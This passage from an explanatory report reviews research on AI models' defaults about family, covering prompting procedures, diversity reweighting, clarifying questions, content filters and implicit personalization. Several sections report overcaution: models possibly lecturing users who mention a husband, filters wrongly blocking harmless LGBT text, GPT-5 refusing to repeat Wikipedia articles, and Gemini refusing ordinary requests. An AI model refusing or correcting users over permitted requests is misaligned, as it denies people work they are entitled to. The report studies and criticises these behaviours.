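But until someone tests whether the models follow these rules when answering questions about family, the rules are evidence only of what Anthropic and OpenAI want. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow their own developers' rules by having one model judge another's answers, and the same approach would work for family questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also announced that the company was releasing its own evaluation prompts, so outsiders could add questions about spouses and parents to them.

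### Asking the model to consider both sides first

Prompts can change answers without further training. A developer can put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant this way in January 2026.

Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *SOCIALGAZE*, tested a longer procedure for judging social conflicts. They took about 1,500 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The model works through each post in three stages:

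1. It summarises the story.
2. It lists the narrator's relevant actions, and then those of the other people involved.
3. It decides whether the narrator was at fault and explains why.

In one post, a woman was walking with her children and vomiting blood when she refused to help an elderly man in a wheelchair. GPT-3.5 called her selfish when asked for an immediate verdict. After the three stages, it cleared her because she was having a medical emergency. Reddit users had also cleared her.

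The team tested several models, all now old, and measured their agreement with Reddit using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "at fault" and "not at fault". On a scale from 0 to 100, the procedure raised GPT-3.5's score by 11.21 points, from 51.82 to 63.03. Smaller models gained less. Vicuna 13B improved by 6.31 points, Llama 2 7B by 4.77 and Llama 2 13B by 0.92, a gain that was not statistically significant.

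GPT-3.5's gain came mostly from blaming fewer people. It had blamed the narrator in 50.77% of posts when asked directly, and did so in 23.98% after the three stages. The Reddit users blamed the narrator in 15.94%. Combining these figures with the published average recall gives a rough estimate of what changed:

| Reddit's verdict | GPT-3.5 agreed when asked directly | GPT-3.5 agreed after three stages |
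|---|---|---|
| Narrator at fault | 76% | 51% |
| Narrator not at fault | 54% | 81% |

The model became much better at identifying people whom Reddit had cleared, and much worse at identifying those whom Reddit had blamed. Average recall across the two groups rose only from 64.93 to 65.80. So the procedure made GPT-3.5 less harsh, but there is little sign that it improved at telling the two groups apart.

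Vijjini and colleagues warn that a higher score doesn't make a model objectively better. They also kept only posts on which more than 70% of the judgements agreed. This gives the test the clear answers it needs, but it removes the disputes that most resemble the argument over what a family is. If most of a community held a narrow view of family, a method that increased agreement with the majority would make the model's answers narrower.

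The procedure didn't remove other biases either. The models judged male narrators more harshly than female ones, with or without the extra stages. A father who asks whether he was wrong to miss a school play could therefore get a harsher answer than a mother would.

The second stage might still help with family questions. A prompt could tell the model to list the kinds of family its draft leaves out, then revise the draft. This is a guess based on a different task, and the editing prompts had weak results in South Asian languages. Asking for variety in general terms may not be enough, since it didn't restore the variety that assistants had lost in the "Once upon a time" stories.

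A user can get a broader answer by naming the families it should cover. A teacher who asks for one story each about a widower, two mothers and a couple without children will probably get all three. But this relies on the user to specify them, and a teacher who asks only for "a story about a family" still gets the model's default.

### Rewarding stories that differ from the default

Diversity methods aim to change how often a model writes each kind of story, without the user having to ask. Rios-Sialer, whose nurse stories an earlier section described, proposes goals for such methods under the name "xeno-reproduction", a term from feminist theory for producing the strange instead of more of the same. The paper describes a class of tasks but doesn't offer a finished method or test any way of carrying them out.

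The proposal scores a change to a model, such as fine-tuning or a new prompt, in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly the model's outputs spread across the chosen features.
- Disruption is how far the new default has moved from the old one.
- Divergence is how much individual outputs differ from the new default.

A weighted sum of these, plus a term for features that the developer wants to target, keep or avoid, gives the total score.

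Balance uses entropy, which measures how evenly something is divided. If s is each feature's share of the total,

H = −Σ s log s

and e^H is the effective number of features in use. The table applies this to two features, different-sex and same-sex couples. The first two rows use Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores from the nurse stories, and the last two are made up for comparison.

| Stories | Different-sex score | Same-sex score | Effective number of couple types |
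|---|---|---|---|
| Written freely | 0.990 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| After "his partner" | 0.683 | 0.199 | 1.71 |
| Matching the 3.5% in the American survey | 0.965 | 0.035 | 1.16 |
| Equal shares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

A model that matched the survey exactly would get a low balance score, because the score is highest when shares are equal. The tested model would also score highly for writing about gay male nurses, even though that result came from a stereotype. A developer who wanted proportional stories would have to add the population's shares as a target, and would again have to decide which population to use.

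Disruption is even easier to raise in the wrong way. On Rios-Sialer's measure, the "his partner" stories are 0.26 away from the free ones. Stories with no couple would be 0.70 away, so a model could score better by dropping the love story. Rios-Sialer acknowledges a similar risk in fine-tuning, that a model might learn to raise its diversity score without becoming usefully more diverse.

The second version of the proposal leaves the model alone and reweights its outputs. If P(y) is the model's probability of writing story y, and d(y) is the story's deviance, or distance from the default, the new probability is proportional to

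P(y) × e^(βd(y))

where β sets the strength of the push. Suppose 1% of a model's love stories are about same-sex couples and the rest are about a man and a woman. With the same two features, the deviance is 0.99 for a same-sex story and 0.01 for a straight one. Setting β to 3 multiplies the odds of a same-sex story by about 19, which raises its share from 1% to 16%. Setting β to 10 raises it to more than 99%, which replaces one narrow default with another. And if the model never writes about a widowed father, no value of β will produce one, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero.

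This would also be slow. A developer has to generate and score many stories to find the default for a single prompt, and would have to repeat this throughout the writing to steer a story. Rios-Sialer suggests training a small program to estimate the default from the model's internal state, but hasn't built one.

Researchers have tested other ways to make outputs more varied, including higher temperature (covered earlier). *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language in which a model reasons affects how varied its outputs are. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that annotations reduce the loss of variety caused by post-training. Neither study measured which families appeared in the outputs, so the settings and plots could vary more while the parents are still a mother and father.

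Rios-Sialer cites research that traces much of the lost variety to the data used in post-training, and concludes that adjusting the settings afterwards won't restore it. If that is right, developers who want more kinds of family in a model's stories should probably start by changing the example answers in that data. A set of a thousand training stories could include widowers, stepfamilies and families with two fathers, each at a rate the developers choose. This would be a larger version of PALMS, with a measurable target.

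### Which failures each method could fix

The methods suit different failures. None of the studies above tested them on answers about family, so the table gives a judgement of what each could do, based on how it works.

| Method | Narrow definition | Omission from stories | Misread relationship | Narrow portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text by or about a group | Possible but indirect | Possible if the text includes families | May help with rare phrases | Best supported, though the effect was small in next-word models |
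| Example answers | Good fit | Needs many examples at chosen rates | Possible with corrected examples | Possible |
| Written rules | Can set the standard | Can set a target | Can require the model to keep stated facts | Can discourage stereotypes |
| Prompting | Good fit | Works if the prompt names the families | A reminder may help | Uncertain |
| Diversity methods | Little use | Best fit | Wrong tool | Possible if the scores cover more than identity |

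A narrow definition of family is probably the easiest failure to correct, although agreeing on a better answer is difficult. One good answer to "What is a family?" can mention every group, and a developer can add it to the training set and check the result within minutes.

Omission depends on how often each kind of family appears across many answers, so no single example can fix it. A model that learned one excellent story about two fathers could still write about a mother and a father in 999 of 1,000 stories. The developer has to decide how often each kind of family should appear.

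Correcting misreadings requires more accurate answers, not more varied ones. If a woman has mentioned her wife, no reply should say "your husband", and a method that rewards unusual outputs could make misreading worse. The Icelandic translation test suggests that general improvement in models may reduce misreading more than any of these corrections.

Portrayals are the hardest to correct, because a rule against stories like the gay man's difficult Christmas would remove good stories along with stereotyped ones. A developer instead has to change how often such plots appear for gay characters compared with straight ones. This would require matched prompts like those in *QueerGen* to choose the training examples and check whether they worked.

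## What can go wrong when the defaults are corrected?

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues ended their discussion of exclusionary norms by warning that avoiding them can make a model's answers less useful. A model that infers from the name "Ludwig" that someone is human, male and Western will usually be right, and the inference may make its answer more useful, but it also excludes the people it doesn't fit. They didn't suggest how to settle this trade-off, though simple arithmetic can help for a single family question.

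### Guess, ask or cover both

Someone writes, "My wife and I want a baby. Where do we start?" and gives no clue to their own gender. The model could assume that the user is a husband and explain how to track ovulation. Let q be the probability that this is wrong, L the cost to the user of a wrong answer, and c the cost of a question. Guessing costs qL on average, and asking costs c every time, so asking is better when

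qL > c

Marriage figures for England and Wales suggest that about 1% of people with a wife are women. But a woman with a wife has more reason than a man to ask where to start. If such couples were five times as likely to send this message, q would be about 5%. It may also be higher among young users, since GLAAD puts the LGBTQ share of Gen Z at more than 20%. Many of them are bisexual, though, and may have a partner of the other sex.

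The times in this example are invented. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and a clarifying question takes fifteen seconds to read and answer. Asking is then worthwhile once q, the probability that the usual answer is wrong, passes 15/600, or 2.5%. The model could instead give the usual advice and add two sentences for couples who need donor sperm. Suppose everyone spends five seconds reading those sentences, and the couples who need them spend another minute on a follow-up.

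| Approach | Average cost if q is 1% | Average cost if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a husband | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ask first | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Cover both cases | 5.6 seconds | 8 seconds |

Covering both cases is better than asking a question here because there are only two. If the advice also depended on the country, the couple's ages and whether they had a donor in mind, everyone would spend 20 seconds reading four extra cases, and answering a question would be quicker.

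The averages also don't show that the loss from guessing falls entirely on one person. The 99 husbands lose nothing, while the one woman loses ten minutes and may lose ten more when she next asks about something else. A developer who thinks this unfair can give L more weight, which makes asking worthwhile at a lower q.

"Do you expect to need donor sperm?" is a better question than "Are you a man or a woman?", because a person's gender doesn't determine whether a couple needs donor sperm. A transgender man with a wife may need it, and a woman whose wife is transgender may not. Asking about donor sperm directly also helps a straight couple with a fertility problem.

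Nobody seems to have measured q, L and c for family questions. A company could estimate q from how often users write back to correct a guess, although some users will leave without correcting it.

### Neutral wording can hide people

A model can also avoid guessing by writing "your partner", which suits most advice. But in stories, neutral wording may leave a missing group as invisible as before.

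The animal stories mentioned earlier are the best evidence of this. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) compares 23,800 of them, collected from six models, with stories by 1,327 readers of a data-journalism site. The readers all continued a line about an animal at a river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories.

| Who wrote the story | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female |
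|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |

Neutral wording seems to be able to hide a bias without removing it. The models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals than people did, and about four fifths fewer female ones. Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral wording may make the bias worse, but their results don't show that it does. OLMo 3 was the most neutral of the six models and had the second-highest share of female animals (3.2%), while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had only 1.8%.

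The study didn't include human characters, so it applies to families only by analogy. Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers spread characters more evenly across genders and leave some characters' gender ambiguous. For families, that would mean writing some stories that clearly have two mothers.

### Do models correct the user instead?

A model trained to avoid heteronormative language might start objecting when users use it. For example, it might give a woman who asks what to cook for her husband an unnecessary reminder that some women have wives. Tint reports a similar problem, with heteronormative prompts tending to trigger guarded or corrective replies.

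The study used seven models, all now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. In the first experiment, each model replied to 500 tweets from *HeteroCorpus*, half of them labelled heteronormative. In the second, the models answered 1,398 pairs of questions from Quora. The two questions in a pair meant the same thing, but GPT-4o had judged one to be more heteronormative. A classifier then scored each reply for 27 emotions and "neutral".

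The next table shows some of the average effects, in standard deviations. A positive number means the label was stronger in replies to the heteronormative wording.

| Label | Tweets | Paired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| Surprise | +0.28 | +0.15 |
| Annoyance | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Disapproval | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Approval | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Gratitude | −2.09 | −0.07 |

The paired questions are the better evidence because the topic stays the same within each pair. All seven models' answers sounded less approving when the wording was heteronormative, and six models' answers also sounded more neutral.

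This is weak evidence for the claim about corrective replies, because Tint never counted them. A model that often corrected its users should have sounded more disapproving, but disapproval was slightly lower on average in both experiments. The argument also relies on the neutral label, where the classifier was least accurate (74%, compared with over 94% for every other label).

The three sample replies don't help much either, because none of them concerns a family. In one, the model declines to explain why people hate Hillary Clinton, which has little to do with heteronormativity. In another, it refuses to suggest mind games to play on men. In the third, it does correct the user, but about transgender people.

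Some of the numbers also look wrong. For Llama 3.2, the effect on gratitude in the tweet experiment was −4.88, which would mean almost every reply to one set of tweets scored above almost every reply to the other. The totals for positive and negative emotion, which Tint's discussion relies on, appear to be sums of the separate effects, so they exaggerate the difference.

Tint also reports that queer slang made replies more negative. Tint scored 500 random pairs of Quora questions by how close their meaning was to 57 slang terms. Replies from all seven models showed less approval and more disapproval the closer a question was to the slang. But random Quora questions probably contain very little queer slang, so the score may have measured informality or topic instead. Tint acknowledges that the test did not compare queer slang with other slang.

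The claim about corrections could be checked with fairly little work by reading a few hundred replies to ordinary questions that mention a husband or wife and counting those that contain an objection. Whatever the count, a developer can broaden a model's assumptions without training it to challenge the user's, and a woman who writes "my husband" is simply stating a fact about herself.

### Kind stories with the same plot

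In 2023, ChatGPT could already write a warm story about two mothers, so newer tests have to detect second-order bias, which is subtler than insults.

Lai (2026), in *Safe but scripted*, wrote ten prompts about everyday romance, each in three versions: two men, two women, and a man and a woman. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3) answered each version once, producing 120 stories. Lai first looked for open bias, such as downgrading a couple's relationship, and found none. With 80 stories about same-sex couples, this rules out a true rate above about 4% with reasonable confidence.

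Lai compared the themes and found a different script for each kind of couple. Two women tended to get an "Emotional Haven", two men were cast as "Future Builders", and a man and a woman got a traditional "Default Template". Lai calls this "benevolent stereotyping".

Asking for more same-sex couples can correct their omission and still leave a stereotype in place. For example, ten of a school's hundred stories might be about two mothers. If the mothers comfort each other in all ten while other couples have adventures, the representation ratio looks fine, but the children still see only one kind of lesbian couple. A developer who trained the next model on these stories would strengthen the stereotype.

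The evidence is thin, though, because each model wrote only ten stories for each kind of couple, and sorting stories into themes takes judgement. Someone who knows a story is about two women may find tenderness in it more easily. A stricter test would hide the characters' genders and ask readers to guess the kind of couple from the plot, much as Ghosal and colleagues did with conversations. Models also write repetitive stories about everyone, so a tester should compare the variety within each group as well as the differences between groups.

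The test used stories about romance, and it would be useful to repeat it with stories about parents. A model might make every story about two fathers a story about adoption, while its stories about a mother and father could be about other things, such as losing the family dog.

### Filters that block harmless text

Companies often run a separate filter over a model's answers to stop hateful or sexual text. A filter that is too sensitive to words such as "gay" could block a harmless story about two fathers.

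Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five such systems on more than half a million texts. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged text about a particular group:

suppression = wrongful flags for the group's harmless text (%) / wrongful flags for all harmless text (%)

Regressions that allowed for a text's length, its source and any other groups it mentioned imply that mentioning LGBT people multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about 1.7 in OpenAI's filter and 2.0 in Llama Guard, Meta's filter. Multiplying the odds by 1.7 raises a 3% chance of a wrongful flag to about 5%. Mentioning straight people made no significant difference in either system. Jigsaw's filter also gave somewhat worse scores to harmless text about LGBT people, but Anthropic's and Google's did not.

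The problem was smaller in the texts most like AI-written stories, such as summaries of films and television programmes. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 3% of those, compared with 20% of the online comments and similar texts, and there was no consistent gap between LGBT and straight content. The filters also tended to flag harmless text about either orientation as sexual.

A filter that blocks too much can still miss real abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial filters, reports that the filters relied heavily on group names. They blocked harmless descriptions containing words such as "gays" and missed hatred of LGBTQ+ people that used coded language.

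This may be hard to fix with a written rule. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and filters on 300 posts containing slurs that some communities have reclaimed. None reliably agreed with members of those communities about which uses were friendly. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Reclaimed slurs are much harder to judge than a sentence about two mothers, so a rule might work better for families.

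People also need a way to challenge a filter. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop where four participants examined a filter for sexually explicit images. They worried most about who had defined "sexually explicit", and noted that people who can't find out why a filter removed their work start to censor themselves.

The main counterargument is that filters can improve. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, mostly citing length, and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time. "Religion and LGBTQ Acceptance" was still among the topics in its category that GPT-5 refused most often. GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion also rose without notice from zero to 20% in early September 2025, so a low refusal rate in one test may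 not last.

Developers can also broaden a model's answers with example answers, which block nothing, but the new stories still have to pass the filter. If 10% of a model's stories were about same-sex couples, and the filter wrongly blocked 5% of those and 3% of the others, their share of the published stories would drop only to 9.8%. The harm would fall mainly on the parents whose story was blocked. A tester could measure it by sending each filter the same bedtime story with two mothers, two fathers, and a mother and father, but no such test seems to exist.

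### Variety where the facts are fixed

In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to make images of people. Users had asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers in 1943, and received pictures of people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where this was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests.

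A text model could make the same mistake about families. If a man asks for a speech for his mum and dad's golden wedding, he has already given the couple's genders. If a pupil asks who could legally marry in England in 1950, an answer that says two women could is false.

This is an argument for varying only the details that the prompt leaves open. It doesn't support a narrow default, even for stories set in the past. A Victorian village could have a widow bringing up her nephew or two sisters sharing a house.

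There is little evidence on whether text models overcorrect in this way. Finkley and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in some jobs that men mostly do, possibly because developers had tried to remove the opposite bias. A test for families could pair each open prompt, such as a request for a speech for "my parents", with one that states who the parents are. The open prompts would show how much the families vary, and the specific ones would show how often the model changed a stated fact. Developers should publish both results, since a model can easily improve on one while getting worse on the other.

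### Answers for a guessed identity

A model could try to avoid these defaults by matching the families in its answers to each user, but it would have to guess when users haven't said who they are. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes how models already infer users' characteristics from stereotyped cues during a conversation without being asked to, which is called implicit personalization.

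Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models for implicit personalization. In matched conversations, the user either mentioned something that hinted at their race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby, or said something neutral. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. With 50 conversations for each of nine kinds of hint, the recommendations changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and hint.

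Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the films in all five models' answers, but hints that the user was White changed them in none. The models may already have treated an unspecified user as White, or those hints may have been weaker.

Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Yan and colleagues had more success by changing the model's internal state. They took the average difference d between its activations (the numbers it computes while reading) in hinted and neutral conversations, and removed that direction from each activation h:

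h′ = h − (h · d / d · d) d

In the three models tested, this method suppressed the influence of some hints at least as well as the instruction did, and mostly preserved general performance. However, it sometimes changed the effects of other hints too. It also requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users can't apply it.

These experiments covered films rather than families, and none of the hints concerned religion or sexual orientation. The closest result for families is from a 2024 test by Vicsek and colleagues, in which two chatbots became less supportive of gay people once users said they were religious. The test doesn't show how a model would respond to mere hints that a user is religious.

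Guesses about rare groups are usually wrong, even when the hint is a good one. Suppose 3.5% of users are gay, as in the American survey used earlier, and that some hint is five times as common among gay users as among others. The chance that a user who drops the hint is gay is

(0.035 × 5) / (0.035 × 5 + 0.965) = 15%

A model that acted on the hint would be wrong roughly 85% of the time. A correct guess could do more harm, because it could out the user. For example, a teenager who hasn't told his parents he is gay might ask for a wedding story on the family computer and get one about two grooms. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that tailoring answers to a person's identity could raise problems of bias, stereotyping and privacy. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also objects that such profiling reduces people to a list of features.

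Tailoring can be useful because good advice often depends on who is asking. The woman in Tel Aviv needed different information from a straight couple, and a Catholic planning a church wedding needs to know the Church's rules. But both can tell the model their circumstances, or answer a question about them, so the model doesn't need to guess. Users should also be able to see and change anything a model remembers about them, because someone who mentioned a husband two years ago may since have divorced.
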